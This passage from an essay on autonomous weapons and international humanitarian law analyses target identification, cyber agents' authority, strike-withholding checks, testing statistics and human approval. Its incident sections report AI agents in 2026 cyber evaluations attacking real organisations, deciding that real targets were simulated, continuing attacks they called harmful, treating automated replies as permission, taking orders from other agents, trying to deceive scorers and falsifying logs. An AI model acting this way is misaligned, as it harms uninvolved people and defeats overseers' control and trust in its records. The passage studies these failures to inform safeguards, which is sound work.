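machines, including the first. The total is 2 when $R$ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Above 1, the infection can keep growing until it runs out of vulnerable machines. An attacker who estimates $R$ at 0.9 when it is really 0.99 is wrong by less than a tenth about $R$ and by a factor of ten about the number of victims. Real networks are less uniform than this, which makes the forecast harder still.

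NotPetya shows how badly target identification can go wrong. In June 2017 attackers hid it in an update to accounting software that many companies in Ukraine used. Having that software served as a crude target profile, which matched banks, shops and the local offices of multinational companies. The code then spread by itself through company networks to other countries, disabling computers at the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drugmaker Merck and a hospital group in Pennsylvania. An American government estimate put the damage at about $10 billion. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military, but Russia denies responsibility.

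Stuxnet and NotPetya both infected machines far from their apparent targets. But Stuxnet checked for a specific plant before it did physical damage, while NotPetya disabled computers without checking whether they had any military connection. NotPetya spread during an armed conflict between Russia and Ukraine, but it might not count as an attack under the narrowest definition, because owners could restore many of the computers by reinstalling their software.

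The same dispute affects proportionality. If a loss of function is not damage, the attacker may ignore it when weighing the expected harm, as well as when deciding whether the operation is an attack. Suppose an operation against a radar's power supply also cuts off 20,000 homes and a hospital. On the narrow view, the outage itself might not count, but foreseeable deaths in the hospital would. Whether patients die depends on how much fuel the hospital has for its generator and how quickly engineers can restore power. Software that has broken into the grid's control system probably won't find either fact there.

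### Authority to enter the next network

The drones in the earlier example could check the edge of their permitted area on a map, but a cyber attack may have to pass through several organisations' networks to reach its target. Suppose a commander authorises an operation against an enemy power controller, and an agent finds that the only way in is through a maintenance company in a neutral country. The commander has not authorised an intrusion into the company, and anyone deciding whether to authorise one would also have to weigh the neutral country's rights.

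A stolen password may open accounts in ten other networks, but that does not give the agent authority to enter them. If a commander approves only the controller as a target, the agent decides which other networks to break into on the way. The commander can instead list the networks the agent may enter and forbid all others. The list rules out some useful routes, so an agent built to maximise its chance of reaching the controller would score better without it.

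### Real systems mistaken for simulated ones

In 2026, AI agents broke into real systems while AI companies and a government institute were testing the agents' cyber skills. The tests had no connection to an armed conflict, so IHL did not govern the break-ins. But the incidents are evidence of how software that picks its own route can mistake its target or exceed its authority.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In six of the runs, which formed three incidents, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Each model's task was to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with a contractor.

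In four runs, the fictional company had the same name as a real website's domain. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online and attacked it. The model obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it did not stop.

In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, expecting the fictional company to install it. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that the model did not know existed, and the model used credentials from that system to go further into the company's network. Like a mine, the package hit whoever set it off, so the model could choose its victims only before publishing it. The model had written earlier that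 publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it later found that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, a check it should have made before the break-in.

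Six runs in 141,006 does not give an error rate for live networks, because Anthropic does not report how often a model encountered a real system. The company considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It notes that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped, but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in late July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it carried out 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks, with internet access deliberately switched on. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious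 case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer, who refused the change. AISI found no resulting harm.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined why the model had treated the maintainer as part of the exercise. The researchers restarted the task just before the attack, using a summary of the model's earlier work, and simulated everything after that point. They then added facts to the summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no link to the test. With about four added facts, Mythos 5 answered more often than not, when asked directly, that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 added facts. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked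 in 3 of 25 samples.

Mythos 5 also often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool, although human programmers use such files too. Every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the errors were merely careless, some would probably have supported the opposite conclusion. IHL requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, but these errors all removed a reason to stop.

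Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. This result depends partly on the question, because the gap between answers and behaviour was clear in three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but the researchers suspect that this was partly because it more often recognised that it might be being tested.

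### Attacks outside the permitted scope

AISI had intended its agents to attack only the simulated network. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they could not, but did not cover how the agents could use the internet. Most of the world's computers were therefore on neither list. When a commander authorizes an attack, any target not included is supposed to be off limits, but nobody had told the agents to treat unlisted systems this way.

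*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when that gap is closed. The researchers wrote 100 scenarios in which an agent had failed at a difficult cyber exercise and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. They ran each scenario five times, with other AI models simulating every website, person and computer. They tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with the safeguards that normally block such attacks switched off.

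According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), 29.2% of Astra's runs ended in a complete attack on an outside software project, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, but it faced fewer scenarios. Some runs ended while an agent was still on an earlier step, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

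The researchers then took the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra to go out of scope and added one sentence: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The sentence clearly helped, but it did not reliably prevent attacks. If thirty agents acted independently, each with the remaining 8% chance of attacking an outside target, at least one would do so about 92% of the time. Because the 8% comes from the worst scenarios, this estimate would overstate the risk in ordinary ones.

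In the ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, and always received the same automatic reply to proceed using its best judgement. It treated this reply as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automatic. Asking is useful only if someone with authority can answer. An agent that has lost contact with its commander should not be able to get approval from the program that keeps it running.

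The main doubt about these results is whether Astra detected that the setting was simulated. It sometimes gave this as a reason to attack, and some of the flaws it pointed out in the simulation were real, but others were not. For example, it claimed that a 64-character string had only 63 characters and must therefore be fake. Souly and colleagues accept that such suspicions may explain part of the difference between models. They add that Astra also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and that going outside the exercise broke its instructions whether or not the setting was simulated.

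### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In the largest incident, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cyber test in July 2026. They were supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave one another messages through a shared software store. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the resulting message board and about 700 joined the attack.

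Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test. They had already worked out how to produce the secret codes that would count as success, but they believed an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes, so they looked for ways to deceive it. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, and according to METR, they did so mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not switched on any check of how the codes were obtained, so the codes alone would have been enough.

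The agents also took orders from one another. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced to it. Nobody had given that agent authority over the others. An agent that accepted an assignment, like the munition that receives a new target from its neighbour, had no evidence that a person had approved it. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined because it might help the group.

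The agents also learned to falsify parts of the record of their actions. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contain clear examples. METR found only small tests of the technique, but warns that larger falsifications would have been harder to detect. In a military operation, such a record might be the only evidence of which systems an agent had entered and why.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they had to rely heavily on AI tools that often make mistakes, so some of their counts are approximate. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. How common such incidents are is unknown, because nobody knows how many runs went as planned.

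### Operations that last for days or months

Agents can already find long routes into well-protected networks without help. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that AISI built without deliberately including a way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the protected research systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

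The test network was much smaller and simpler than most real ones, and it had automatic protection but no staff responding to the intrusion. The testers had also switched off one of Windows' defences, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But the models received only a goal and worked out the route themselves. A commander who approved the same kind of goal on a real network would not know at the start which systems the agent would break into.

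Agents that could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight are still a projection. A simple extrapolation of earlier trends suggests that they might become feasible between 2028 and 2030, assuming that the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every seven or eight months and that the tests used to measure this resemble real operations. Progress may be faster, since AISI writes that task length has been doubling faster in its own narrow set of cyber tasks.

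Such an agent might rent or hijack computers to work from, run many copies of itself and move when defenders found it. The owner of a hijacked computer might well be a civilian with no part in the conflict. If the agent targeted military communications that also carried warnings of a nuclear attack, a mistake about what a system was for could cause a crisis far more dangerous than the operation could justify. The agent's ability to survive a shutdown would also make it harder to recall. If the operator learned in the third week that the target had become a hospital's system, they would have to reach every copy, including any that had moved to computers they did not know about.

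## Checks that can stop an attack before it is committed

Since an operator may be unable to recall a munition or a cyber agent, designers can make it withhold force until it passes a check. Suppose a loitering munition detects what looks like one of the three rocket launchers in the earlier example. Its software permits the strike only if four values pass: authority, target confidence, expected civilian harm and the age of the information. If any value fails or is missing, the munition does not strike, so a near-certain identification cannot make up for an expired order.

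| Value | What the munition needs | When it withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A signed order that lists targets, area, time and number of strikes | The order has expired, does not cover this strike or lacks a valid signature |
| Target confidence | The chance that this object is an approved target, allowing for other traffic nearby | The chance is below the minimum |
| Expected civilian harm | An estimate for everyone within reach of the weapon, and the commander's limit | The estimate is above the limit |
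| Age of information | The times when sensors last observed the target and its surroundings | Either observation is too old |

People set all the limits before launch, including the one on civilian harm.

All four values have to pass, so the order of the tests affects the result only because values change while the tests run. The munition can check most of its authority almost instantly with a clock and a map, so it should start there and skip the slower image analysis for any object outside the permitted area. It should then identify the object before estimating the harm, because the harm depends on what it would hit. Just before commit time, it should check its authority again, along with the age of its information. If pictures may be at most ten seconds old, a five-second-old picture passes at the start of a six-second analysis but is too old by the end.

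Programmers can easily make a missing value count as a pass. In standard computer arithmetic, comparing a missing number with a limit gives the answer "false". If the rule is "withhold if expected deaths exceed two", the munition therefore strikes when the estimate is missing. If the rule is "strike only if expected deaths are two or fewer", it does not strike. If a database stores an empty field as zero, the munition strikes under either rule.

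For every decision, the munition should record the four values, their sources and times, the limits and who set them, and the software version. It should also record the strikes it withholds, because otherwise nobody can find out how often the check stops lawful attacks. A munition destroys its own memory when it strikes, so it has to transmit the record first, and the commander must decide beforehand whether it may strike if jamming blocks the transmission. The attack software should not be able to edit the record, because some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident learned to falsify theirs.

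### False inputs

An attack can pass all four tests even if the values used in them are false. Suppose an enemy with 20 launchers sets up 60 plywood copies, and the munition's target profile matches 95% of the launchers and 80% of the copies. It will match 19 launchers and 48 copies, so only 28% of its matches will be real. If the software was never tested on decoys, it may still report high confidence. Hitting plywood in an empty field mostly wastes a munition. Hitting it near houses is much worse, because it exposes civilians to a risk that the commander accepted only to destroy a real launcher.

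One false value can also affect several tests. Suppose the enemy transmits false satellite-navigation signals that shift the munition's calculated position by 500 metres. The munition may then calculate that it is inside the permitted area when it is outside, check the wrong part of the no-strike list and count the residents of the wrong street. The authority and harm tests can both pass because they use the same wrong position. A munition that also estimates its position from its own movements could compare the two positions and treat its position as missing if they disagree.

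The recorded age of information can be wrong without deception. If a relay drone receives a picture taken at 12:00 and stamps it with the time of forwarding, 12:09, a nine-minute-old picture looks new. The check has to use the time the sensor took the picture.

Requiring several drones to agree before a strike helps less than it seems to if they share a fault. Suppose each drone mistakes a certain lorry for a launcher 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, three drones all make the mistake in one case in a million. If half of each drone's errors come from a flaw in the software they all run, all three make the mistake in about one case in 200. Adding more drones with the same software cannot bring the rate below that.

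### Arkin's ethical governor

In 2008 and 2009 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, described a check of this kind in research funded by the US Army. He called it an ethical governor, after the device that regulates a steam engine. It sat between the software that chose a robot's actions and the controls that carried them out, and it could block any lethal action.

The governor first turned sensor readings, maps and mission data into statements such as "the target is within the kill zone". It then compared these statements with two sets of rules. One set held prohibitions from the laws of war, and nobody could change it without two-key permission. The other held the mission's rules of engagement, which could forbid an attack or require one. The robot could fire only if no prohibition applied and at least one rule required the attack. Finally, the governor searched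 for a weapon and a release point that would keep civilian harm at an acceptable level.

Arkin and two colleagues demonstrated a prototype governor on a simulated drone armed with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside its kill zone. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In the other, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor chose a bomb release point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

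These scenarios show that the rules worked when the inputs were correct. Arkin made a major assumption that robots would be able to identify targets accurately and report how certain they were, which the demonstration did not test. The prohibitions also did not block an attack when the information they depended on was missing. If the cemetery had not been on the map, the rule against attacking near it would not have applied.

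Another weakness was that the governor's search started with the most effective weapon and tried a weaker one only if it found no acceptable release point. In the prototype's invented figures, the bomb had a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and could harm civilians up to 2,000 feet away, while a Hellfire had a 20% chance and could harm civilians up to 20 feet away. Four Hellfires would have had a 59% chance, if each succeeded or failed independently. A commander might have preferred four Hellfires to risking the people in the taxi, but the governor stopped searching once it found an acceptable way to use the bomb.

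It also limited civilian harm according to the target's military importance, rated from one to five. The most important targets, rated five, effectively had no limit, because even "high" collateral damage was allowed. Arkin described these values as hypothetical.

His design would also send military lawyers a message to review after an engagement, which he hoped would discourage soldiers from attacking illegally. He told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he got little or no feedback from the Department of Defense about whether it would use the work.

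### Legal tests as filters

Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, base a hypothetical system on a commander's targeting cycle. The system generates possible attacks, each a combination of target, weapon and timing. It predicts the results of each attack and gives it separate scores for military advantage and civilian harm. Each attack must then pass five filters: weapons treaties, the commander's goals, proportionality, minimising harm, and choosing the least dangerous of several similar targets. The system ranks the attacks that pass all five by military advantage.

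The filters use explicit rules that a lawyer could inspect, but the numbers they use may come from neural networks that nobody can fully explain. Separating the two makes errors in the legal reasoning easier to find. However, a lawyer could confirm that the system had correctly compared a harm of 3 with a limit of 4 and still be unable to tell whether 3 was a reasonable estimate. The system would learn to produce such numbers from examples that people had rated, so it would also learn any bias in their ratings.

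One of the filters shows how hard it is to translate the law into a formula. To minimise harm, the system picks the attack with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. An attack with a harm of 1 and an advantage of 2 has a ratio of 0.5, and one with a harm of 3 and an advantage of 10 has a ratio of 0.3. The system would choose the second, although it causes three times the harm. That choice may be right if only the second attack would achieve the commander's aim, but if both would, the law favours the less harmful one.

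Kwik and colleagues write that they designed the system "deliberately" optimistically, with one machine performing every legal test. They do not claim that it can be built, accept that distinguishing combatants from civilians may still be very difficult, and leave technical verification to later work. They say that the legal tests should continue until the last moment before the attack, but their list of modules includes none that checks whether the order is still valid or how old the information is.

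### Rules of engagement that software can read

Newer proposals often put the check around a language model that plans or coordinates missions. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) includes rules for a model that controls equipment at a checkpoint. The model may not use lethal force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent, and an operator's instructions cannot override the rules of engagement. The rule "If intent is ambiguous, default to defensive monitoring" withholds force by default, but it depends on the system detecting the ambiguity. The system also retrieves rules from a database and uses a second language model to validate decisions. If retrieval misses a rule or the second model misreads it, the rule may have no effect.

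Other designs restrict who can permit an attack. The defence example in *Policy Cards* (2025), a format for machine-readable rules, forbids a mission-planning assistant from using force on its own, refers target designations to a person and logs every override. The example shows that the format can express such rules, but not that a system would obey them under attack. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that some classes of engagement should require approval from several officers, each with a separate control, so that one compromised component could not authorise force. The paper illustrates control of a mission plan with a fictional search-and-rescue drone.

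A system can also make one legal test a strict requirement and score another. The hypothetical weapon in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) may act only if it can positively distinguish targets from non-targets with high confidence. It then scores proportionality, and a higher score makes permission to engage more likely.

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a more useful kind of test. A monitor checks every plan, tool call and result from a simulated decision-support agent that works with casualty records, landing zones, routes and logs of who has authority. The experiment uses 400 cases in each domain. It also measures how often the monitor refuses permissible actions, which matters because a monitor that blocked everything would otherwise look perfect.

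*An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) tests a physical boundary by ordering language models to fly a drone far outside a permitted area. It judges the result from flight data, not from the models' own reports. A trial could succeed because the model refused the order or because the control software blocked the flight, and the paper scores the two separately. The distinction matters because a model's refusal does not show that the software would have stopped the drone.

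### How many successful tests are enough

The core of that experiment used five trials per mission. Five successes out of five would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 45%. More generally, if a check fails with probability $p$, the chance that it passes $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which for large $n$ is about

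$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 400 trials and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.75%. To show that a check fails less than once in 1,000 times, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. With one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of trials, and testers need about 4,700 trials to make the same claim.

Only trials in which the check should withhold approval count towards this claim. If testers fly 3,000 simulated missions but only 60 include a civilian vehicle that resembles a launcher, the upper bound on the probability of wrongly approving such a vehicle is 5%. The trials must also be independent. Running 30 scenes a hundred times each does not give 3,000 independent trials, because those 30 scenes may never expose a flaw that a new one would.

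The bound applies only to conditions like those in the tests. An enemy who learns that fog or a certain paint pattern confuses the check will try to attack in fog or use the paint. Trials with random weather and cooperative targets provide no bound for that case.

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that AI agents weaken the assumptions that let testers generalise from a test to the field. For example, an agent that keeps a memory may behave differently a week later, even if nobody has updated it. They think testing can still support narrow claims, such as how a system behaves within a defined set of missions, if the methods mature. They also want test evidence to have an expiry date and somebody to be responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

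These limits affect the legal review of weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. According to the ICRC, the reviewer must be satisfied that the weapon is lawful in its normal or expected circumstances of use. If a weapon has succeeded in 3,000 trials over open desert, the reviewer therefore has evidence for using it there, but should not approve it for towns on that basis. Conversely, Kwik and colleagues point out that a weapon that is poor at recognising civilian objects might still pass a review if its designers intend it to operate only underwater.

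The ICRC says states must review a weapon again if a modification changes its function or effects, including when machine learning changes how it selects targets. If a software update could affect the check, the earlier trials may no longer support the claim. Repeating 3,000 trials after every monthly update would be expensive in the field but perhaps manageable in simulation, provided testers have shown that the simulation matches reality.

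A successful review does not make every later attack lawful. In the ICRC's view, technical safeguards such as self-deactivation mechanisms do not by themselves satisfy the duty to take precautions. A commander who uses a weapon with a well-tested check must still decide whether the weapon suits the particular attack.

### The error rate of human approval

Many proposals rely on a person to approve the strike, but that person can wrongly reject a machine's output or wrongly trust it. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the combat system of the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot it down. In 2003, the established practice of Patriot missile crews was to rely on the automatic settings, and failures in the automated tracking and identification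 systems contributed to two accidents that killed three people.

Automation bias is relying too much on a machine, and algorithm aversion is rejecting its advice without good reason. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for both in about 9,000 adults across nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was correct.

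Participants changed their answers in 23% of the trials with advice. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least AI background, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Participants also switched more often when the task was harder. These rates measure reliance on advice rather than error, since a switch could correct a mistake. In the practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing, so many had good reason to doubt their own answers.

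Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier sample. In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. The advice appears to have been correct in about half of those trials, so these figures understate the risk when it is wrong. For trials with wrong advice, the adjusted estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

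The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates algorithm aversion. The cadets' 516 trials are close to the total number of easier trials with AI advice, so they seem to include trials in which people had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

The results suggest that training may help, but the comparison cannot prove it. Cadets were better at the task from the start, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with 52% for the public, and they took the survey three years later. The experiment also differed from real use because no lives depended on the answers and participants made their own identification before seeing the advice. An officer who approves a machine's proposal sees the machine's answer first and may be more inclined to accept it. Armed forces could copy the experiment's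 order by hiding the machine's answer until the reviewer has given one.

The value of human approval depends on what the reviewer can check. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer who accepts 8% of those lets eight through, and one who accepts 18% lets 18 through. A reviewer who has no information beyond the software's output may let through nearly all 100.

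In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 published a disputed report on Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly marked people in Gaza as suspected fighters. The report cited six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds reviewing each target, and the magazine reported that the review often consisted of confirming that the target was a man. The officers also said that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong. If the report is right, the review could catch few of those errors, since most of the people wrongly identified as fighters would also have been men.

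The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether somebody is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. Kahn and colleagues think reports that reviews lasted only seconds are likely incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. They say this in a footnote that cites a single newspaper article, which is not enough to settle the dispute. Records of how long each review took, what the analyst consulted and how many proposals analysts rejected would be much better evidence than either side's description.

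### The cost of withholding

Commanders can object that if a check stops every attack that is in doubt, real launchers will escape and kill people. The enemy can also exploit such a check, because if missing data stops an attack, jamming one sensor or radio link may protect a whole battery.

Suppose a force considers 100 strikes, 90 on real launchers and ten on civilian vehicles with four people in each. Without the check, 40 civilians die. With it, the force avoids nine of the ten mistaken strikes, so four civilians die, but it also withholds 27 of the 90 correct strikes, and those launchers survive. If each surviving launcher kills one person on average, the total is 31 deaths, which is fewer than without the check, but if each kills two, the total is 58, which is more.

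The law does not let an attacker strike a vehicle that is probably civilian just because such a calculation favours the strike. But the calculation matters when people decide how much stricter than the legal minimum the limits should be, and what counts as a feasible precaution. Crews may also switch off a check that wrongly stops 30% of lawful attacks.

Withholding a strike does not always mean losing the target. The munition can circle for another look, refer the decision to an operator or leave the target to a different weapon. Arkin's design also allowed the robot to use tactics that would reduce uncertainty about a target. These options work better against a fixed radar than against a launcher that will fire in a minute.

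Commanders can also supply some values in advance. A ship's crew facing incoming missiles has no time to make a new estimate of civilian harm, but its commander could certify that no civilian ships or aircraft will be in the firing area for the next ten minutes. The gun can then use that certificate, but it must stop firing if the certificate expires or its radar detects something slow that could be an airliner. For attacks on land, designers can reduce the effect of jamming by giving the munition sensors that work without a link, although some lawful attacks will still fail.

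To answer the objection properly, testers would have to measure wrongly withheld strikes as carefully as wrongful ones, with jamming and decoys in both sets of trials. They should also give the same scenes to experienced crews. Crews also hold fire when in doubt, so testers should count against the check only the lawful attacks it stops beyond those a careful crew would have stopped.
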